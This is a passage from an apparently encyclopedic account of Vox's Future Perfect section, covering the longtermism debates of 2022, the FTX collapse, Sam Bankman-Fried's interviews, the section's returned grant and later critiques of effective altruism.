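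Whether any project passes is a harder question. Greaves and MacAskill raise the case of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and would not have thought of helping the scientific revolution along. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this can't make it irrational to act on one's best estimates, and that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

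They also show how gloomy the estimates would have to be before bed nets won. Suppose that only 10^14 people are still to come, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by 0.001 percent of itself. The billion then saves

10^14 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^4 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and so do 25 times as much good. Raise any one of the three assumptions a hundredfold, however, and AI safety comes out four times better than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider the gloomy combination unreasonable, though they grant that this is contentious.

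The calculation's weak point is that it contains only positive numbers. A commenter on *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, a summary of the revisions, thought Greaves and MacAskill had said too little about how their proposed projects could go wrong despite good intentions. Matthews had raised the same worry about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

### People in need now

Samuel thought the most intuitive objection was that it is unjust to put future people before those living in misery today. A utilitarian, who cares only about the total of good consequences, may not find this compelling, but someone who also believes in justice and basic rights will.

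MacAskill is not simply a utilitarian, since he writes in the book that the ends do not always justify the means and that people should respect "moral side-constraints", such as the rule against harming others. But he told Samuel that moving some money from present people to longtermist causes does not violate anyone's rights. Samuel answered that withholding money for health care or housing does harm people in a sense, even if by omission, and that those who see these as basic rights may think it wrong.

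Her answer works better against governments than against donors. A citizen can plausibly claim health care as a right from a rich state, but it is harder to see how a patient has that claim on one particular philanthropist, who must leave most of the world's needs unmet anyway. But Greaves and MacAskill do address governments. They argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and doing so involves no serious side-constraint or large personal sacrifice. They apply this to how societies spend money. They leave open how much a society would have to give up, saying only that rich ones are nowhere near the limit.

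In a footnote, they ask whether their view could justify atrocities, the charge Torres had pressed hardest, and use the guillotine as their example. They write that even if the French Revolution led to a more democratic world, the ban on such acts is close to absolute, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. The second point is reassuring only if people in the middle of a revolution can tell which killings are unnecessary.

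Greaves was uneasy with her own conclusion. She told Samuel that committing fully to it was like "standing on a pin over a chasm", because she might put all her effort into reducing existential risk and achieve nothing, when she could certainly have helped people alive today. On the last page of his book, MacAskill writes that he does not know how much the present should be willing to sacrifice for future generations. Samuel considered this the key question and wrote that, without an answer, strong longtermism is basically "intergenerational justice" with more maths.

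### More people, bigger bets

The argument for the third station relies on the total view of population ethics, which holds that good lives make the world better, so a world with more of them is better, other things being equal. MacAskill at first found this view unintuitive but later accepted it. He concludes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good, which gives a moral case for settling space.

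Samuel thought this treats well-being as valuable in the abstract, when it matters only because creatures feel it. She called this a category error and cited the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Many people share the intuition. But a defender of the total view can agree that well-being exists only in creatures and still think it good that there are more happy ones. Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, even though that child does not exist yet. Defenders of neutrality therefore need to explain why a terrible life counts against creating someone but a wonderful life does not count in favour.

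Her larger fear was that the idea might lead people to see almost any risk as worth taking for the sake of a vast and happy civilisation among the stars. She compared this to Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that Americans had a mission to settle their continent, and quoted Isaiah Berlin's warning that those who hope to make mankind happy forever will accept any sacrifice to achieve it.

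MacAskill himself gave the example of a Silicon Valley technologist who believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level problem-solving abilities) has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of creating a utopia, and so rushes to build it. If the value of the future is *V* without AGI and *U* in the utopia, and nothing changes in the other 85 percent of cases, the expected gain from building AGI is 0.10(*U* − *V*) − 0.05*V*. This is positive whenever *U* is more than one and a half times *V*, a condition that is easy to meet for anyone who thinks a civilisation twice the size is twice as good.

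MacAskill said that this was not the sort of person he wanted building AGI, and that AGI might have to be delayed beyond his own lifetime to make it safer. The total view supports him. If humanity has a million years ahead, waiting ten years loses one part in 100,000 of the future, while reducing the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 4 percent saves one part in 100. A consistent believer in the total view should be very patient, unless waiting means that someone more careless builds AGI first.

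Samuel worried more about excitable believers than consistent ones. She asked MacAskill whether his distinction between thinking a future is important and thinking it is important enough to override every other moral rule was too subtle for people who are not philosophers. He replied, "Maybe that's accurate."

### Who sets the weights

Samuel turned for an alternative to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had joined the movement in college because she wanted to help people in poverty. Cotra said she had felt "a little bit bullied by or held hostage by" the argument for longtermism. She ended up working on AI risk anyway, after concluding that AGI could arrive as early as 2040 and might cause human extinction, so people could worry about it without caring much about the distant future.

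Open Philanthropy still had to divide hundreds of millions of dollars between causes, and Cotra's task was to work out how. If it only counted beneficiaries, longtermist causes would always take priority. Even a 1 percent chance that a view with 10^14 future beneficiaries is right gives an expected 10^12, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Cotra and her colleagues recommended worldview diversification, which avoids this. The funder treats near-termism that counts only humans, near-termism that also counts animals, and longtermism as separate outlooks, and first gives each a share of the budget in proportion to how plausible it seems. It then moves some money towards unusually good opportunities and adds a bonus for longtermism, the view on which the most is at stake.

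A view with 1 percent plausibility would therefore start with 1 percent of the money instead of all of it. This prevents calculations about distant galaxies from taking all the funding away from bed nets, but Cotra gave Samuel no rule for the size of the bonus, and a large enough bonus would bring back the original problem.

Samuel's own complaint was that somebody has to choose which worldviews count and how plausible they are, and that this choice is political. She drew on Carla Cremer, an Oxford scholar who had co-written "Democratising Risk". The paper argued that it was "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous" to tie the study of risks to all humanity to the beliefs of a small and powerful minority. Cremer wanted people lower down in the field to have more control over funding. She also wanted funders to pay for critical work, since researchers who depend on longtermist money may be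 afraid to criticise longtermist ideas. Samuel added that MacAskill was helping to decide where the Future Fund's money went.

Samuel credited the fund for a programme that let selected people make their own grants, with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and reported that the programme had already given out more than $130 million. That is almost exactly the total for all the fund's grants and investments by the end of June, so the programme's share was probably much smaller. The fund also chose the grantmakers, so the programme fell short of democratic control. Like Matthews, Samuel disclosed Bankman-Fried's grant to Future Perfect.

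Cremer's other proposal was the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and decide together, as some countries have done on abortion and climate policy. This would bring in many more points of view, but it wouldn't represent future people, who can't be selected. Samuel had noted that elected governments routinely give less weight to people not yet born. An assembly might do the same, and by Cremer's argument longtermists would have no grounds for overruling it.

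### The argument continues

A week later MacAskill spoke with Samuel again, joined by her colleague Bryan Walsh, on the Vox podcast The Weeds. The episode, Vox's *Who decides how we'll save the future?* (2022), was about an hour long and subtitled "The case for – and against – longtermism". Its notes referred listeners to the articles by Matthews, Piper and Samuel. By the end of September MacAskill had complained in The Atlantic's *Effective altruism's philosopher king just wants to be practical* (2022) that people think his views aren't justified unless he is "doing the most extreme version" of them.

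Unlike Samuel, Piper agreed with 99 percent of the book's worldview. She reviewed *What We Owe the Future* outside Vox, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and reported that the general public had liked it better than effective altruists had, and that even longtermists objected to it because they did not share its priorities.

Her main complaint was that MacAskill shows that people have sometimes changed the distant future but doesn't ask how often those who try succeed. The founders of the United States created a lasting political system, but she asked how many others founded governments in the same period that soon collapsed. She doubted that even abolition was a longtermist achievement on MacAskill's terms, because his argument is about effects over thousands of years, and without the abolitionists slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer. Ending it was still a triumph for the enslaved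 and their descendants. Effective altruists who prefer clean water or vaccines, she wrote, doubt that anyone can predictably help future people, but almost never say that those people don't matter.

Piper thought the emphasis on values made sense only if powerful AI was coming and would lock in today's values. She and MacAskill disagreed about how AI is likely to go wrong. In a footnote, he put the chance of humans losing control to AI this century at around 3 percent. He thought it more likely that people would succeed in giving AI systems goals but choose narrow, 21st-century ones. Piper, like most longtermists working on AI, expected that people would not know how to set those goals. Improving human values is urgent if MacAskill is right, but won't help much if Piper is, because people won't know how to give AI systems those values.

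Piper therefore preferred work on preventing extinction within the next century, such as better protective equipment and testing wastewater for new diseases. Engineers can test whether a better mask works, even though nobody can measure how much it reduces the odds of extinction. This kind of longtermism also largely avoids Samuel's objections, since people alive today have plenty of reason to want such work. Samuel feared that longtermists would gamble recklessly on utopia, but Piper wrote that most longtermists she knew were scared, and that she found that fear missing from the book.

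Future Perfect took no single position on longtermism. On 20 October, six weeks after Samuel's article, it published Matthews's profile *Hilary Greaves is the world's leading philosopher of the long-term future* (Vox, 2022), with a standfirst that praised Greaves for "asking hard questions about what we know". The profile was part of the Future Perfect 50, a list of people whom the section credited with building a better future. In *The Future Perfect 50*, Low (2022) recommended the list to effective altruists and picked out, among others, the founders of a project to eliminate lead poisoning, the anti-nuclear campaigner Setsuko Thurlow and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against unjust algorithms.

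## The FTX collapse and the section's reassessment, from November 2022

On 11 November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had made Bankman-Fried rich, filed for bankruptcy. The company, valued at $32 billion until that month, had let his hedge fund, Alameda Research, use FTX customers' deposits, and roughly $8 billion to $10 billion was missing. The Future Fund's team, including MacAskill, resigned the day FTX filed and said it was unlikely to honour the grants it had promised, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he did not know which was stronger, his rage at Bankman-Fried or his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception".

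### "Mostly a front"

Two days later Piper, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for a profile earlier in the year, sent him a message on Twitter. She wrote in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself* that she did not expect an answer, because people under investigation by two federal agencies don't usually reply. He answered on the night of 15 November, and Vox published the exchange the next day.

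In the earlier interview, Piper and Bankman-Fried had discussed whether it is acceptable to do unethical things for the greater good. He had told her that there must be "some line", and that running a harmful business also makes it harder to find partners for good works. When Piper now asked whether he had meant it, he said it was "not true, not really". She asked if "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. He said yes, or at least a lot of it was, and that such talk is "what reputations are made of, to some extent".

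The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* reported that critics of effective altruism immediately took this as proof that the movement was a sham. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) at first read it similarly. Then the philosopher Eden Lin pointed out what Piper's question referred to. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried was withdrawing only his earlier claim that one shouldn't break ordinary moral rules for the greater good, so he could still have been a sincere effective altruist. Bankman-Fried's spokesperson later said that he did "deeply believe" in the movement. Another commenter, Joseph Rachiele, thought he had taken back even less, only the remark about partners, and still believed there was some line that shouldn't be crossed.

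Lin's reading, that Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism and thought its goals overrode the rules against fraud, fits the conversation best. It is worse for the movement than the popular reading, that he was a cynic borrowing its language, because it raises questions about what the movement taught him rather than just embarrassing it. But Bankman-Fried had just admitted to saying things for the sake of his image, so these messages are weak evidence of what he believed.

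He also complained that he had thought he was talking to a friend. Some effective altruists took his side in the discussion under *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, where Piper defended herself. She denied that they were friends. In May she had explained to him the rules for speaking on the record, and before publishing she had emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about their conversation. He had replied without objecting. She conceded that she had taken less care than usual to check that he understood he might be quoted, because $10 billion was missing and she felt a duty to find out how. When one reader insisted that she must have known he would not want the messages printed, Piper agreed that she had expected him to be angry about the tone and contents.

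"It is not my job to protect EA, and that's not what I do," she wrote. In 2019 she had promised that Future Perfect would report it if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts. The section seems to have kept to that standard when covering Bankman-Fried, which was harder because his family foundation had given it a grant three months earlier.

Vox published Samuel's response on the same day, 16 November, under the title "Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning". She recounted a lunch that Bankman-Fried had with MacAskill when Bankman-Fried was a student. He wanted to work on animal welfare, and MacAskill persuaded him that he would do more good by "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. The lunch explains why he went into finance but not why he took his customers' money, since many other people have earned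 to give without stealing.

In Vox's podcast interview *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, Samuel discussed the movement's future with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then ran Open Philanthropy. They talked about how utilitarianism had influenced the movement and how the movement might reform. In September, before the collapse, Karnofsky had written that effective altruists were trying to maximise something they could neither define nor measure reliably, and that "by default, that seems like a recipe for trouble".

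### What Matthews blamed, and what he didn't

Matthews took a month to write about the collapse. He had expected Bankman-Fried to give billions to good causes, and he was too angry and depressed to say much, which made his editor impatient. He lost sleep over how much of himself he saw in Bankman-Fried, who had also grown up among left-leaning intellectuals in a college town and discovered utilitarianism young. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* appeared on 12 December, the day police in the Bahamas arrested him.

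Matthews did not blame longtermism. He looked at what Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy had funded under that name and found that the money went overwhelmingly to preventing disasters that could kill billions of people, such as pandemics, bioterrorism and accidents with AI. The case for preventing these does not depend on concern for future generations, since a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths among people already alive. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe was pressing Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on preventing the next pandemic, and Bankman-Fried was ready to fund work on nuclear security after the MacArthur Foundation had pulled out of it. Matthews could not see how these efforts had gone wrong.

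This is a good defence of the grants, but it is less informative about how longtermism may have affected the way Bankman-Fried made the money. New Statesman (2023) recounted interviews in which he argued that someone who earns in order to give should take bigger gambles, because doing good has no diminishing returns. That is doubtful for global health, where GiveWell had already run short of good enough projects in 2021 and a second billion would have bought less than the first. A donor who hopes to protect trillions of future people can always imagine a use for another billion, so longtermism does seem to remove one ordinary reason for caution, though it doesn't justify theft.

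Matthews also defended taking billionaires' money, arguing that American politics leaves reformers little choice. Unions represented 20.1 percent of American workers in 1983 but 10.3 percent in 2021, and even the Economic Policy Institute, the country's most influential union-aligned think tank, got only 14 percent of its funding from them. The Garland Fund, a rich heir's philanthropy, had helped pay for the strategy that led to the lawsuit ending legal school segregation. Matthews acknowledged the scholar Megan Ming Francis's argument that the fund also drew the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against lynching, which mattered more to Black activists at the time. He still would not have wanted the fund to stay out.

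He called the arrangement "definitely anti-democratic" but thought the alternative was a total victory for the status quo. That may be reason enough to accept rich donors in general, but it doesn't justify depending so heavily on one of them. By Matthews's own figures in August, Bankman-Fried held almost half of the movement's wealth.

Matthews blamed the dominance of philosophers. Academic philosophy rewards people for following an argument to a surprising conclusion, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes the conclusion for a plan. Bostrom's paper saying that utilitarians should prioritise colonising the galaxy is valuable for showing what a theory implies, but the theory may be badly wrong. Matthews thought the sudden arrival of billions of dollars had eroded the distinction between thought experiments and decisions. He wanted funders to say plainly that they were fighting specific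 risks.

Matthews also blamed the lack of any barrier between Bankman-Fried and his giving. People in Bankman-Fried's charity and political networks had emailed Matthews ideas and copied Bankman-Fried in. At the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, professional staff separate the donor from the grants. Matthews argued that if Bankman-Fried had given his money to an independent foundation, his disgrace would not have tainted the pandemic groups he supported. That is probably true of their reputations, but it has no bearing on the fraud, which took place at an exchange and a hedge fund. An independent foundation would also still have lost its future income.

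### Double or nothing

His most serious charge was that Bankman-Fried had acted on utilitarianism without any guardrails. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried in a podcast whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything, and Bankman-Fried said he would.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02^10, about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or roughly 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which 1,024 Earths exist, and each further round makes survival less likely. Cowen said that this would end in ruin, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

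Matthews thought Bankman-Fried might have run his companies the same way. According to a then-unconfirmed account, Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, told staff that in the early summer of 2022 she and Bankman-Fried had to choose between letting Alameda default and using FTX customers' money to save it. A default would have left them with FTX. If they used the customers' money, they might keep both companies or lose both, a gamble the researcher David Dalrymple compared to a double-or-nothing coin flip. Matthews concluded that Bankman-Fried had probably committed extreme misconduct "precisely because he believed in utilitarianism and effective altruism".

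The coin flip describes the decision well, but it doesn't establish the motive. People who knew nothing of utilitarianism have also taken clients' money to cover trading losses, hoping to put it back before anyone noticed. Ellison reportedly told employees that only four people knew about the arrangement. Such secrecy suggests that they knew customers would never have agreed, but that is consistent with ordinary fraud as well as a philosophical experiment. One effective altruist, in *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to*, insisted that the crucial issue was financial crime rather than risky bets or lost donations.

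Matthews proposed tempering the theory. Most people would refuse to kill a healthy person for organs that could save several others, and he thought that when a theory leads to such a repugnant conclusion, one should add a rule against it or drop the theory. He compared Bankman-Fried to Trotsky, who justified terror by its ends and helped to build the state that murdered him. But MacAskill had already endorsed such constraints in his book, and he said after the collapse that the movement had emphasised honesty and ordinary moral limits for years. If so, the movement had stated these limits, but nobody was checking whether its biggest donor observed them.

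The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made a similar objection. He agreed with Matthews that the movement was immature and too sceptical of established ways of running things, but he didn't accept that philosophy was to blame. He argued that philosophy doesn't tell anyone to install a philosopher-king, and that the trouble with philosopher-kings comes mostly from their being kings, not philosophers. He thought replacing the 30-year-old philosophers with equally young anticapitalist activists would not help, and wanted more people with institutional experience, who would often be older. Daily Nous noted that Chappell also holds that utilitarians have good practical reasons to respect familiar moral rules, since people who make a new calculation for each decision tend to do worse.

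Chappell seems right that an independent board and a competent accountant could have stopped the fraud and protected FTX's customers, whatever its founder thought about the St. Petersburg paradox. Matthews and Cowen saw that paradox, an old puzzle in probability, in the game.

Matthews did not want to give up on effective altruism. GiveWell estimated that donations it directed to four charities had saved 57,000 lives in 2021 and about 159,000 since 2009. He was proud of his own part in that, and he ended his article with a plea not to abandon the movement. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* dismissed the article as "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors".

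### Future Perfect's $200,000

Defector focused more on the money. Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation, had awarded Future Perfect $200,000 in August 2022, a little over half of what Rockefeller had paid for the section's launch. The grant was for a 2023 reporting project on how obstacles to technology and innovation hold back human progress. Matthews and Samuel had disclosed the grant in their articles that summer. The Intercept, which had received $500,000 from the same foundation, admitted to Defector that it had left the disclosure out of a November article mentioning Bankman-Fried.

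Vox paused the project after the collapse. In his December article, Matthews wrote that in hindsight he wished the section had not taken the grant, but that he did not regret the decision given what anyone knew in August. Newsrooms were short of money, and he had seen little reason to think this money was ill-gotten. He said his colleagues were discussing "what's the best way to do good with it", since money they returned might not reach the victims. That worry was reasonable, but it was an odd question to ask about funds that might belong to someone else, and it was close to the kind of reasoning he was criticising in Bankman-Fried.

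Defector objected that grants like this one lead newsrooms to depend on very rich patrons, and argued that they need public funding and democratic control instead. It didn't think Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty. It asked Vox how much of the money was gone and who would decide what to do with the rest, but Vox didn't reply at first.

On 19 December a Vox spokesperson told Defector that the section had "expended" $14,000 before the news broke and intended to turn over the balance "if and when a restitution fund is created". The balance was $186,000. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*, relaying a CNN report, printed "suspended" instead of "expended", almost certainly by mistake. Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022) named the spokeswoman, Priyanka Mantha, and reported her saying that Vox had already spent the $14,000.

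ProPublica (2022), an investigative newsroom, announced the next day that it would return the $1.6 million it had received from the foundation. In November 2023 it agreed to pay the group handling FTX's bankruptcy, which was repaying customers. A way to repay the money therefore existed within a year, but Vox does not seem to have announced using it.

### Cremer's warning

In January 2023 Future Perfect published *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) by Cremer, a critic who named the section among the outlets that effective altruist donors had funded. Samuel had discussed her paper "Democratising Risk" in September. Cremer argued that the movement had relied on individuals with good intentions when it needed institutions that would limit the damage if those individuals turned out to be wrong. She did not consider longtermism or utilitarianism the root of the disaster. She blamed effective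 altruists for not building a place where they "could be wrong safely", rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried.

She had met him in 2018, when she was finishing a biology degree. A senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the cause, and she flew to Oxford for a trial day at Alameda. The founders went into another room to compare notes on the candidates, and by halfway through the day she had given up on joining.

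A year later someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body. It described a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", which staff would give to conference attendees. The draft subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for an IQ above 120. It gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI or for the movement's own organisations. The man behind it told her that they had dropped the idea. The draft shows that some people in charge had begun to rank causes and people much as critics suspected, though it does not prove that the ranking was ever policy.

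In February 2022, nine months before the collapse, she spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing protection for whistleblowers, reports on conflicts of interest, less reliance on the movement's big donors, and democratic control of grantmaking. The meeting led to no changes. She believed such measures would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried.

This is plausible for whistleblowing. Most of the effective altruists who helped start Alameda had left early on, partly because of how Bankman-Fried ran it, and they could have warned the others. It is less plausible for democratic grantmaking, because a wider vote on where to send the Future Fund's money would not have revealed where the money came from. Cremer herself noted that Enron thoroughly evaded its own extensive conflict-of-interest reporting. She therefore asked for local groups to experiment with methods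 of collective decision-making and for Open Philanthropy to pay researchers to compare the results.

### Afterwards

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Beck's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2026) quoted a February post from Bankman-Fried's X account that praised Donald Trump for welcoming cryptocurrency companies back to America. Bankman-Fried formally applied for a pardon in June. According to Fortune's *Sam Bankman-Fried*, the White House said his chances were slim, and members of Congress from both parties opposed a pardon.

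Piper has since left Vox. Matthews went to work for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2019, Piper said Future Perfect would probably refuse Open Philanthropy's money.
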